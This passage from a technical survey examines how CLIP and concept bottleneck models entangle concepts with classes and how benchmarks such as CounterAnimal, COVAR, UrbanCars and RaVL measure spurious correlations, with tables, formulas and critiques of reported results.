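Blurring the relevant part lowered the concept embedding model's scores by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than blurring a random area did. Yet the blurring changed the model's species prediction in 19% of cases. The small drop may be partly because a probability close to 1 moves little even when the evidence weakens. Even so, the user sees the prediction change while the reasons displayed for it stay nearly the same.

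### Implications for CLIP's concept scores

The audit's percentages don't apply to CLIP, which learned from captions rather than bird labels, but the conditions that caused trouble in the audit do. CLIP's image vector also draws on the whole picture, and captions that describe the species instead of the photograph work rather like class-level labels. In Kazmierczak and colleagues' comparison within bird species, CLIP's scores did not distinguish visible features from hidden ones, as these conditions would predict.

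Cosine similarity doesn't prevent the problem. In a standard bottleneck model, a concept score can rise just because the image's feature vector is long, and that length is correlated with the class. Like CLIP's scores, the ResNet-50's scores in the audit didn't depend on length, yet the species could still be identified from them 72% of the time. When Saralajew and colleagues made all concepts share one feature vector, as they do in CLIP, the figure was 65%, while concept accuracy dropped from 96% to 83%.

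The audit also affects how to test CLIP on birds, because agreement with class-level labels partly measures species recognition. CLIP could score well by recognizing a cardinal and predicting the species' usual features.

### Concept labels from vision-language models

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares expert labels with labels from vision-language models. The researchers gave every model the same list of concepts so that differences would come from the labels and not the vocabulary. The tasks were to find a red pill in computer-generated scenes (Shapes3D), predict the gender label of celebrity photographs (CelebA), and identify the birds in CUB.

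The audit first measured how well three models' labels matched the experts'. Precision is the share of reported concepts that are present, and recall is the share of present concepts that the model reports. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Source of labels | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32%, 30% | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18%, 64% | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% |
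| LLaVA-Phi3 | 13%, 13% | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% |

CLIP had some advantage because the researchers used true labels to fit its threshold for each concept. All three did badly on Shapes3D, although colours and simple shapes should be easy. The researchers suspect this is because artificial scenes are unlike the training data.

The excellent results on birds call for some caution. The researchers describe the 112 concepts as sufficient to identify the species, which is true of class-level labels but not of the individual annotations in the audit. If the reference labels were class-level, a model could match them by knowing the species. The LLaVA prompt also had a slot for the class name. Grounding DINO was among the detectors that did little better than guessing when Luo and colleagues edited essential parts out of photographs.

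The researchers then trained bottleneck models on these labels and measured four aspects of concept quality. Concept accuracy is an AUC. Leakage compares how well the predicted and the true concepts reveal the class. The test ranks the k concepts from least to most correlated with the class, trains one classifier on the first ℓ predicted concepts and another on the first ℓ true ones, and compares their F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall):

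gap(ℓ) = F1(predicted, ℓ) − F1(true, ℓ)

LEAK = (1 / kZ) · Σ max(gap(ℓ), 0), summed over ℓ from 1 to k

Z scales the result so that its maximum is 1. The concepts at the start of the ranking should be almost useless for predicting the class, so if their predicted values work well for this, those values contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

Disentanglement is 1 if each predicted concept helps recover only one true concept, and 0 if it helps recover all of them equally. Some true concepts are naturally related, so impurity counts only differences from those relations.

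The next table compares the model trained on expert labels with LF-CBM, which learns from CLIP's scores.

| Task and labels | Class F1 | Concept accuracy | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, experts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Shapes3D, CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| CelebA, experts | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| CelebA, CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| CUB, experts | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
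| CUB, CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Class predictions are about as accurate with CLIP's concept labels as with expert labels, but concept predictions are far less accurate. On Shapes3D, the score for "green object" was also affected by green walls and floors, so the binding problem also occurs in the bottleneck. The concept accuracies are more useful for comparing models than as absolute values. An AUC of 0.25, for example, would mean that the model usually ranks images without the concept above images with it, which seems unlikely.

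On the CUB bird dataset, LaBo, another model that uses CLIP's scores, had the same concept accuracy as LF-CBM (0.25) but a class F1 of only 0.27. The researchers attribute LaBo's poor result to its direct use of CLIP's scores, whereas LF-CBM builds its concepts on features from a network that had already learned to recognise CUB's species. If they're right, most of LF-CBM's class accuracy comes from what that network had learned about species, not from the concepts LF-CBM names.

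The leakage score for LF-CBM on birds is nevertheless almost zero. The formula counts only information beyond what the true concepts provide, and class-level concepts already identify the species completely. With such labels, the score would not detect the kind of leakage the audit found. Still, across all 75 trained models, leakage tended to increase with class accuracy (a correlation of 0.64).

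### Absent canoes and present swans

Explanations of individual images show users how concept bottleneck models go wrong. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) derived the list of concepts from CLIP's own features. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each CLIP vector as a combination of a few active units out of thousands. They then named each unit after the closest of 20,000 common English words and trained a linear classifier on the units.

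Rao and colleagues' model classified a photograph of a lagoon as a natural lake. The strongest concept behind the decision was "canoeing", although nobody in the picture was canoeing. Rao and colleagues suggest that CLIP or their own model had learned to associate canoeing with lakes. The model also classified an indoor bus station as an airport terminal, and the concepts behind that decision included "plane".

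These two errors are hand-picked, and they may come from wrong unit names as well as faulty detection. The unit called "canoeing" might respond to calm water with trees behind it, which no single word in the vocabulary describes. When the researchers removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, the units for bridges were named "prague" and "lisbon" instead. A user who sees the word "canoeing" is misled whether the name or the detection is wrong.

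Removing a concept can correct a model even when the concept's name is wrong. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of land birds on land and water birds on water, then tested it on all four combinations of bird and background. Its concepts included "gull" and "ducks" as well as "forest", "beach" and "canoeing". Deleting the concepts that weren't birds raised accuracy from 71% to 87% for land birds on water and from 58% to 71% for water birds on land. Deleting "canoeing" can help as long as its score contains information about the background, but correcting that score for a single photograph requires it to measure canoeing. Accuracy for water birds was still 20 points higher on water than on land, so "gull" and "ducks" may also depend partly on the water.

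Ozdemir explains CLIP's ordinary class predictions through a long list of concepts. A matrix A turns the image vector v and the vector t of the class name into concept values, and the contribution of concept j is the product of the two:

contribution(j) = (vA)ⱼ × (tA)ⱼ

The contributions add up to the class score. For ImageNet's flamingo, the ten leading concepts include "pink or reddish feathers", but also "a swan", "a cygnet", "a large, white bird" and "orange and white stripes". For the black swan, they include "a father duck", "a duck call", "a person feeding the duck" and "a reddish-brown breast", but not black feathers. Both lists use contributions averaged over nine photographs. For a single picture of the sea, the top concepts included a hammock and a paddleboard, which Ozdemir says belong to the class but aren't visible in the image.

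The formula makes such results likely even if the image's concept values are sound. Suppose "hammock" has a value of 0.2 for the image and 0.6 for the word "sea", while "grey clouds" has a value of 0.5 for the image and 0.2 for the word. Multiplying each pair gives the hammock a contribution of 0.12 and the clouds only 0.10, although the clouds are in the picture. The explanation therefore mixes what CLIP detects in the image with what it associates with the class name.

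The concepts also drift from their names during training. With CLIP's own concept vectors as the matrix A, accuracy on the classes used in training was only 1.3%, so Ozdemir adjusted A to imitate CLIP's predictions, which raised accuracy to 67%. The adjusted vectors were related to the originals but far from identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.65.

Removing the top ten concepts changed 16.9% of predictions, compared with 1.4% for ten random concepts. The top ten therefore affect the output, but most predictions stay the same without them. An average image activates 490 concepts, so a list of ten omits much of the basis for a prediction.

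### Remedies that localise concepts

While CHILI filters CLIP's scores after training, other researchers build location into the bottleneck itself, and their methods differ in what they enforce.

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) produces a heatmap for each concept, combines it with CLIP's concept scores for the whole image, and predicts the class from the result. Training rewards correct classes, correct concept labels and sparse maps, but it doesn't use labels for where a horn or a wing is. The whole-image scores also remain an input, so information from elsewhere in the picture can still affect the prediction.

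On RIVAL-10, which has outlines for 18 attributes in ten classes, SL-CBM's concept accuracy was 90%, compared with 86% for CSS, an earlier CLIP-based model. Its concept maps overlapped the outlines slightly less (16.2% versus 17.1%). The maps scored higher only on the share of the highlighted area that falls inside the outline (45% versus 39%), so they are more precise but cover less of the feature. The comparison also uses different heatmap methods, since SL-CBM produces its own maps while those for CSS come from Grad-CAM, which did poorly on CLIP transformers in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

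*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) constrains more directly which image regions determine each concept score. The method cuts the image into patches and uses CLIP to score each patch separately against every concept. These scores guide the learning of one prototype per concept, a vector that represents what the concept typically looks like up close. A loss then penalises the model when the regions that influence a concept score differ from the regions that resemble its prototype. Because CLIP processes each patch on its own, its scores for a patch of a bird's wing can't be affected by the bird's head.

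However, the main network still processes the whole image, and it learns its concept scores from the class labels and the location loss, with no separate loss for concept accuracy. In the audit, training on class labels put species information into the local scores.

Jeon and colleagues tested the LCBM model on birds, other animals, cars and skin diseases. GPT-4o judged whether the concepts behind each decision were present in the image, and LCBM did better than the other models on three of the four datasets. GPT-4o may share the models' bias toward reporting expected parts, since generative models often report parts that someone has edited out of an image. Jeon and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM maps with the marked positions of parts, but the location loss uses nearly the same calculation as Grad-CAM, so some improvement on this test is almost guaranteed.

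The deletion test by Saralajew and colleagues is more independent. They blanked out the part that a concept refers to and measured how far the concept's score dropped. They report that bottleneck models without expert labels kept 87–90% of the score, whereas a model that relied only on the named part should have lost most of it.

The BagNets in the audit are stricter, because their architecture prevents a score from depending on anything outside its patch. This restriction reduces accuracy, and the head results show that it doesn't ensure that the model relies on the right patch. Which patch the model relies on depends on the labels, and individual annotations improved localisation on the body from 18% to 46% without any change to the architecture.

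### Whether some leakage is useful

Saralajew and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, as long as it stays in the right place. If the list for ibises and egrets contained white wings but no beaks, the two birds would have identical concept values, and no correction could separate them. Leaked information could make the model more accurate and less fragile when a user changes a score. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* mentions earlier experiments in which leakage made models more robust to corrections.

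CUB's list, at least as annotators filled it in, is incomplete in this sense, since their labels identify only 37.5% of the birds. The audit therefore offers a partial test of the argument. When BagNet-33 also learned from species labels, the extra information went into the named scores and lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. The concept embedding model kept much of its extra information in hidden vectors. Its concept accuracy was as high as the standard model's and its species accuracy was 4 points higher, which is closer to the result expected under the defence. But its displayed scores still hardly changed when the relevant part was blurred, so moving some information elsewhere hadn't tied the scores to the visible features.

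Class accuracy can't show whether using a longer list of concepts solves the problem. For birds, the original version of LF-CBM used 370 concepts and the original version of LaBo used at least 2,000. Both classified better than the versions limited to 112, but some of their concepts, such as "loud, rasping voice", can't be seen in a photograph. Each added concept gives the last layer another input, which can improve class accuracy even if the concept's name is meaningless.

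The defence is most convincing when the model keeps other information separate from the named concepts and reports it as such. An ibis classifier could have a separate "other evidence" score for the red face and legs. The last layer would then be less likely to give the curved beak a weight of 3, and a user who saw no curve could set the beak score to 0 without changing the prediction from ibis to egret. Concept-class entanglement puts the same evidence inside the "curved beak" score, where the user cannot separate it from the beak.

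## Benchmark tests: the spurious correlations that result

If CLIP associates stripes with zebras, it can give a wrong answer when a user asks about either one. The association is a spurious correlation, because it helps on typical pictures but fails on those where one appears without the other. Several benchmarks collect or create pictures of this second kind. Most of them test a related association, between an animal or object and its usual background.

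### Three directions of error

The errors differ in what CLIP infers from what:

- **Class implies concept.** CLIP gives "stripes" a high score for a zebra whose stripes are out of the frame. This is concept-class entanglement itself.
- **Concept implies class.** CLIP calls a striped horse a zebra.
- **Background implies class or concept.** CLIP calls any large animal on snow a polar bear, or gives "white fur" a high score because of the snow.

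A model can make some of these inferences much more readily than others. In the invented data from the theory section, 1,800 of the 2,000 zebras have visible stripes, so guessing stripes from a zebra would be right 90% of the time. But 9,800 photos in total show stripes, so guessing a zebra from stripes would be right only 18% of the time.

| Benchmark | What the model has to name | What varies | Direction tested |
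|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | A celebrity's hair colour | Gender | Class implies concept, if gender counts as the class |
| GenderBias-VL | A person's occupation | Gender | Concept implies class |
| Tinted skin photographs | Melanoma or not | Amount of red | Concept implies class |
| RaVL's planted pairs | A digit, garment or object | A red rectangle or a second object | Concept implies class, loosely |
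| CounterAnimal | An animal | Background, in real photographs | Background implies class |
| COVAR | An animal or object | Background, size and viewpoint, in edited photographs | Background implies class |
| Waterbirds | Land bird or water bird | Background | Background implies class |
| UrbanCars | City car or country car | Background and a second object | Background implies class |

None of these tests the first direction as directly as Kazmierczak and colleagues' comparison of images with and without a visible feature.

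### CounterAnimal

Older robustness benchmarks mostly came from the mistakes of models trained on ImageNet, so they could miss shortcuts that CLIP learned from the web. Wang, Lin and colleagues built the CounterAnimal benchmark to find those shortcuts (*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, 2024). For each animal, they collected 300 to 800 photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They removed unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand, using 14 labels such as snow, grass and water.

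They then had one CLIP model classify the photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the animal's "easy" group, and the one with the lowest became its "hard" group. The final benchmark has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

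For polar bears, which ImageNet calls ice bears, accuracy fell from 97.62% on snow to 70.91% on grass. Accuracy for vultures fell further, from 88% against the sky to 42% in trees. The table gives averages over all 45 animals. The first row shows results for the model that Wang and colleagues used to choose the groups.

| Model and training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
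| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet labels | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

Wang and colleagues classified backgrounds as easy or hard by the first model's accuracy, although they describe the easy ones as common and the hard ones as less common but plausible. This method guarantees a large drop in accuracy for that model. The other CLIP models were not used in the selection and still lost between 9 and 24 points, so the hard backgrounds are difficult for CLIP models in general.

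However, ImageNet-trained models were also less accurate on the hard photographs. They may have learned some of the same shortcuts, or the photographs may be difficult for other reasons. With the ViT-B/32 architecture, OpenAI's CLIP lost 8 points more than the ImageNet-trained model, and with ViT-B/16 it lost 7 points more. These differences may be inflated, because a CLIP model's errors determined which photographs counted as hard.

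Wang and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of CLIP's training can produce such shortcuts. Their encoders are linear, and each image has two noisy features, one for the animal and one for the background. The background matches the animal's class with probability p in training. When the two conflict at test time, the error rate is at least about

1 − Φ(κ), where κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / √[(1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²s²]

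Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is the strength of the background feature (the animal feature has strength 1), and σ and s are the noise in the animal and background features, respectively. If μ = 2, σ = 1, s = 0.5 and p is nearly 1, then κ is −0.4, so the model is wrong at least 66% of the time when the background conflicts with the animal. By a companion formula, it is right at least 98% of the time when they agree.

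The theorem requires a background that is a strong signal and almost always matches the class, but mathematically this second feature could be something else, such as stripes.

In a follow-up experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on nine classes of objects, each shown against its own background colour in 80% of images. They then tested it with the colours reassigned. Fine-tuning with CLIP's contrastive objective was not meaningfully better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, even when the captions named the background colour. Naming a feature in the caption is evidently not enough to separate it from the class if the two still usually occur together.

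### How many errors come from the background

Photographs with different backgrounds often differ in other ways. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, for example, while one in water is usually standing. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi used CCI, the masking method they introduced in *Concept Regions Matter*, to check how many of the errors on CounterAnimal come from the background.

CCI blocks CLIP's attention to one group of similar patches at a time and measures how far the image's similarity to a text falls:

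w(k) = (s − s(k)) / Σ (s − s(j)), summed over all groups j

Here s is the original similarity, s(k) is the similarity with group k blocked, and w(k) is that group's weight in the heatmap. For each misclassified photograph, the researchers made a heatmap for the class CLIP wrongly chose. They used the heatmap's overlap with outlines of the animal and the background to decide which had caused the error. They also used GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, to assess whether the chosen class looked similar to the correct one.

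On CounterAnimal, CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in each group. Background-driven errors therefore account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-percentage-point difference between the groups' error rates. Confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, made up about 60% of all errors.

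This shows that not all of the drop in accuracy measures reliance on backgrounds, but the count probably misses some of the background's influence. Suppose the animal in a photograph adds 0.20 to the score for "polar bear" and 0.21 to the score for "brown bear", and snow adds 0.03 to the score for "polar bear". CLIP would correctly answer "polar bear" on snow but wrongly answer "brown bear" on grass. The heatmap for "brown bear" would then fall on the animal, so CCI would attribute the error to the animal, even though restoring the snow would correct it.

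A better test keeps the animal the same and changes only the background. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 backgrounds, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then changed the object's size, the viewpoint and other factors. The resulting benchmark, COVAR, has 396,000 images.

Changing the background with an editing model lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by 24 points on average. Some classes lost almost nothing, and three lost more than 50. This test is more controlled than CounterAnimal, though the editing may also have distorted some objects.

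The researchers tested 18 CLIP variants and reported background-driven errors as a share of all errors. That share can rise just because a model makes fewer errors of other kinds, so the last two columns of the table give background-driven errors as a share of all images.

| Model and training data | Accuracy, varied backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Share of all images | Share of all images, object shrunk |
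|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7% | 30% |
| ViT-B/32 SigLIP2, WebLI | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16% | 34% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 7% | 25% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 7% | 22% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 6% | 20% |
| ViT-H/14 (378 px), DFN-5B | 65.2% | 15.9% | 6% | 18% |

Shrinking the object makes background-driven errors about two to four times as common, apparently because CLIP relies more on the rest of the picture. When the object kept its original size, confusion between similar classes was still the most common error for most models.

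### Features that suggest the wrong class

A direct test of the second direction would put a zebra's stripes on a horse and count how often CLIP classifies it as a zebra. None of the benchmarks in the first table does this, and the evidence on shared textures and body parts is limited. The closest evidence concerns colour. Recolouring an eggplant yellow shifts CLIP's prediction towards "lemon", and CLIP tends to label a lemon purple when an eggplant is next to it.

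Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for unexpected features behind CLIP's predictions. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide each image vector into components, as Rao and colleagues did for their bottleneck model. They then estimated how much each component contributed to a score y:

R = a · ∂y/∂a

where a is the component's activation. R approximates how far the score would fall if the component were switched off. For each ImageNet class, they recorded the usual contributions on real images of the class. They then examined other images that also scored highly for that class, and flagged any component whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual level.

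After checking the flagged components by hand, they had more than 220 failure cases of four kinds:

- 76 involved words with several meanings, such as "crane".
- 78 involved compound names such as "Egyptian cat", where an image may match only part of the name.
- 57 involved spurious visual cues.
- 21 involved text visible in the image.

About two thirds of the cases therefore come from the wording of the class names, which is a different problem from entanglement. The counts also don't measure how often each kind of error occurs in practice, because one case can cover many images or only a few.

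Dreyer and colleagues then compared classification by text prompt with linear classifiers trained on the same image vectors. Spurious cues affected CLIP's text-prompt classification less than the linear classifiers, but ambiguous names and visible text affected it more. On CounterAnimal, by contrast, supervised models did better than CLIP. The choice of test images may explain part of the difference. CounterAnimal consists of photographs on which a CLIP model performed poorly, while Dreyer's test includes 50 known artefacts of ImageNet, the dataset used to train the linear classifiers.

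In one experiment on colour, researchers trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma in photographs of skin, using vectors from a CLIP model specialised in skin lesions. Adding a red tint to the photographs lowered the classifier's accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier had evidently learned to associate red with lesions other than melanoma. When the researchers randomly varied the vectors along the "red" direction during training, the tint lowered melanoma accuracy by only 5 percentage points.

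Because only the tint changed, this shows that a visible feature can determine the class. However, the trained classifier linked red to the diagnosis, so the result doesn't show that CLIP's own text scores do the same. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) finds a related effect for gender, where slightly changing the hue or masking objects can alter the predictions of several vision-language models.

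### Model size and training data

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models, which have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and cover 24 training datasets. Its main measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group of images in a benchmark. CelebA's photographs are divided into four groups by gender and by whether the person is blonde. UrbanCars has eight groups, because the car type, the background and a second object (such as a traffic light or a cow) each have two values.

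The table gives rank correlations between each property of a model and its results.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The researchers also made 26 comparisons in which only model size changed. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied widely. With SigLIP2 at one resolution, worst-group accuracy was 82% for the base model, 34% for the large model and 50% for the next size up.

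Such swings suggest that worst-group accuracy measures more than shortcuts. A model that did not use the background, but recognised 95% of trucks and only 40% of compact cars, would still have a worst-group accuracy of 40%. The wording of the prompts also affects the results. With a larger set of prompts, the correlation between model size and the UrbanCars result rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

CelebA is similarly weak evidence that class implies concept. Accuracy is usually lowest for blond men, which would fit a model that partly infers hair colour from gender. But this suggests bias only if accuracy is higher for blonde women, and the study doesn't report the gap. Other researchers left CelebA out of their tests because they found no significant gender bias in CLIP's zero-shot predictions on it.

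The results seem to conflict with CounterAnimal, where larger models had smaller drops in accuracy and more data made little difference. Breaking down the UrbanCars results by group helps to reconcile them. Model size correlated with accuracy almost as strongly when only the background was misleading (0.49) as when nothing was (0.52), but the correlation fell to 0.25 when only the second object was misleading and to 0.16 when both were. Larger models may therefore cope better with unusual backgrounds, as CounterAnimal suggests, while still relying on accompanying objects.

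The benefit of more data may also be limited to small datasets. For models trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection, average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 21% with 13 million examples, 41% with 128 million, 62% with a billion and 61% with 12.8 billion. The smallest of these models recognise very little (their ImageNet accuracy is 4%), so their poor results are weak evidence about shortcuts. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) found that increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion examples didn't weaken a SigLIP model's association between gender and occupation.

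Sarridis and colleagues found that models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B did 25 points better on UrbanCars than models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, and they attribute the difference to data curation alone. Their other figures don't support this claim. DFN-2B is also curated, but models trained on it averaged 63%, about the same as the 62% for the loosely filtered LAION-2B. The models trained on different datasets also differed in design. Careful filtering probably helps, since DataComp and DFN models did well on CounterAnimal too, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

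### Repairs as evidence about causes

If a change to one part of CLIP removes a shortcut, that part probably contributed to it. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to attention heads. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, is the one Kazmierczak and colleagues compared with CHILI.

The researchers used Waterbirds, a dataset that shows land birds and water birds on both land and water. They selected the images where the background conflicts with the bird and compared how much each attention head contributed when CLIP was right and when it was wrong. Heads that contributed more to wrong answers probably carry information about the background, and those that contributed more to right answers probably carry information about the bird. The method replaces each background head's output with its average over the dataset. It also uses text descriptions from GPT-4o to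 find directions that separate the two classes, and strengthens the bird heads along those directions. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Change to CLIP | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Background heads averaged | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Bird heads strengthened | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

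The same changes to random heads made the results worse, so the choice of heads matters. Averaging the background heads helped all three models, which is good evidence that those heads contribute to the errors. But strengthening the bird heads helped more, especially for ViT-L/14. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that CLIP underweights information it already has about the bird.

The full method raised accuracy on CounterAnimal's hard photographs by only 0.4, 0.2 and 1.1 points for the three models. Yeo and colleagues reused the background heads they had found on Waterbirds, which may not be the right ones for CounterAnimal's 45 kinds of animals. The small gains also fit Agarwal and colleagues' finding that the background causes few of the errors on those photographs.

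Switching off the background heads reduced CLIP's ability to name the background much less than switching off a different head did. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the background heads represent the association between background and bird. The network can therefore represent an association at least partly separately from the two things it connects.

On GenderBias-VL, a set of generated pictures of people at work, CLIP recognised some occupations much better for one gender. For the ten most affected occupations, the average gap was 74 points with ViT-B/16, and the repair reduced it to 10. Unlike with backgrounds, the heads for gender and for its association with occupations were the same. The researchers suggest that this is because gender is part of the person and takes up less of the image than a background does. Stripes are also part of the zebra, so it might be just as difficult to remove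 their association with zebras without damaging the recognition of stripes.

Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *RAVL*, created the correlations themselves. They fine-tuned CLIP-style models on data in which a visual feature usually accompanied one class. In the digit images, for example, the feature was a red rectangle, and in COCO photographs it was one of the annotated objects or attributes. They kept a case only if the model had learned the link in both of these ways, with a gap of more than 10 points each time:

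- It recognised the class less well when the feature was missing.
- It recognised some other class less well when the feature was present.

The researchers repeated each case with three random seeds, for a total of 654 cases. These show that co-occurrence in the training data is enough to cause such errors. They don't show how often it does, because the researchers discarded the cases in which the model hadn't learned the link.

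The repair method RaVL first divides the images into regions and groups similar ones. It then looks for groups that resemble the wrongly predicted class and whose presence changes accuracy. Across the 654 cases, 62% of its ten highest-ranked regions contained the planted feature, compared with 21% for a random ranking. RaVL then fine-tunes the model again with a loss that pushes the class name away from the suspicious regions and matches it to the others.

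In the 106 realistic cases where the first step had worked best, worst-group accuracy was 31.0% with standard fine-tuning, 37.7% when the model saw selected examples more often, and 40.8% with RaVL. The paper's "8.2%" improvement is the relative gain from 37.7% to 40.8%, or 3.1 points. Showing selected examples more often achieved about two thirds of the total gain, which suggests that the balance of the training data matters more than whether the loss compares whole images or regions. Most of the problem remains, since the model still gets about 59% of the worst group wrong with RaVL.

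Varma and colleagues also searched 12 off-the-shelf models for shortcuts. CLIP ViT-B/16 recognised 79% of fast food restaurants when the picture included a shop sign and 31% when it didn't. The model may be using the sign as a shortcut, but a sign can also be legitimate evidence, for example when it names the chain.

### Whether background shortcuts are a form of entanglement

Background shortcuts and concept-class entanglement probably both arise from co-occurrence in the training data. Snow appears with polar bears much as stripes appear with zebras, and Wang and colleagues' theorem applies to both features. The planted correlations also show that CLIP-style models can learn such links from co-occurrence alone.

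A background shortcut is weak evidence that concept scores are wrong. If CLIP labels an animal a polar bear because of the snow, it must first have detected the snow, so its score for "snow" could be reliable even though its score for "polar bear" is not. Concept-class entanglement, by contrast, makes the concept's own score unreliable.

Removing background shortcuts evidently doesn't make concept scores reliable. Locate-Then-Correct raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 21 to 30 points, but when Kazmierczak and colleagues used it to detect visible concepts on ImageNet, it did only slightly better than guessing. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Methods that work by region also can't separate a zebra from its stripes, though they can separate a bear from the snow.

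Concept entanglement and spurious correlation are most closely linked when a background raises a concept's score, as when Rao and colleagues' model detected "canoeing" in a picture of an empty lagoon. CounterAnimal's photographs could test for this more systematically, though Wang and colleagues measured only whether CLIP named the animal. A polar bear's fur is about as visible on grass as on snow, so a reliable score for "white fur" should be about the same in both.
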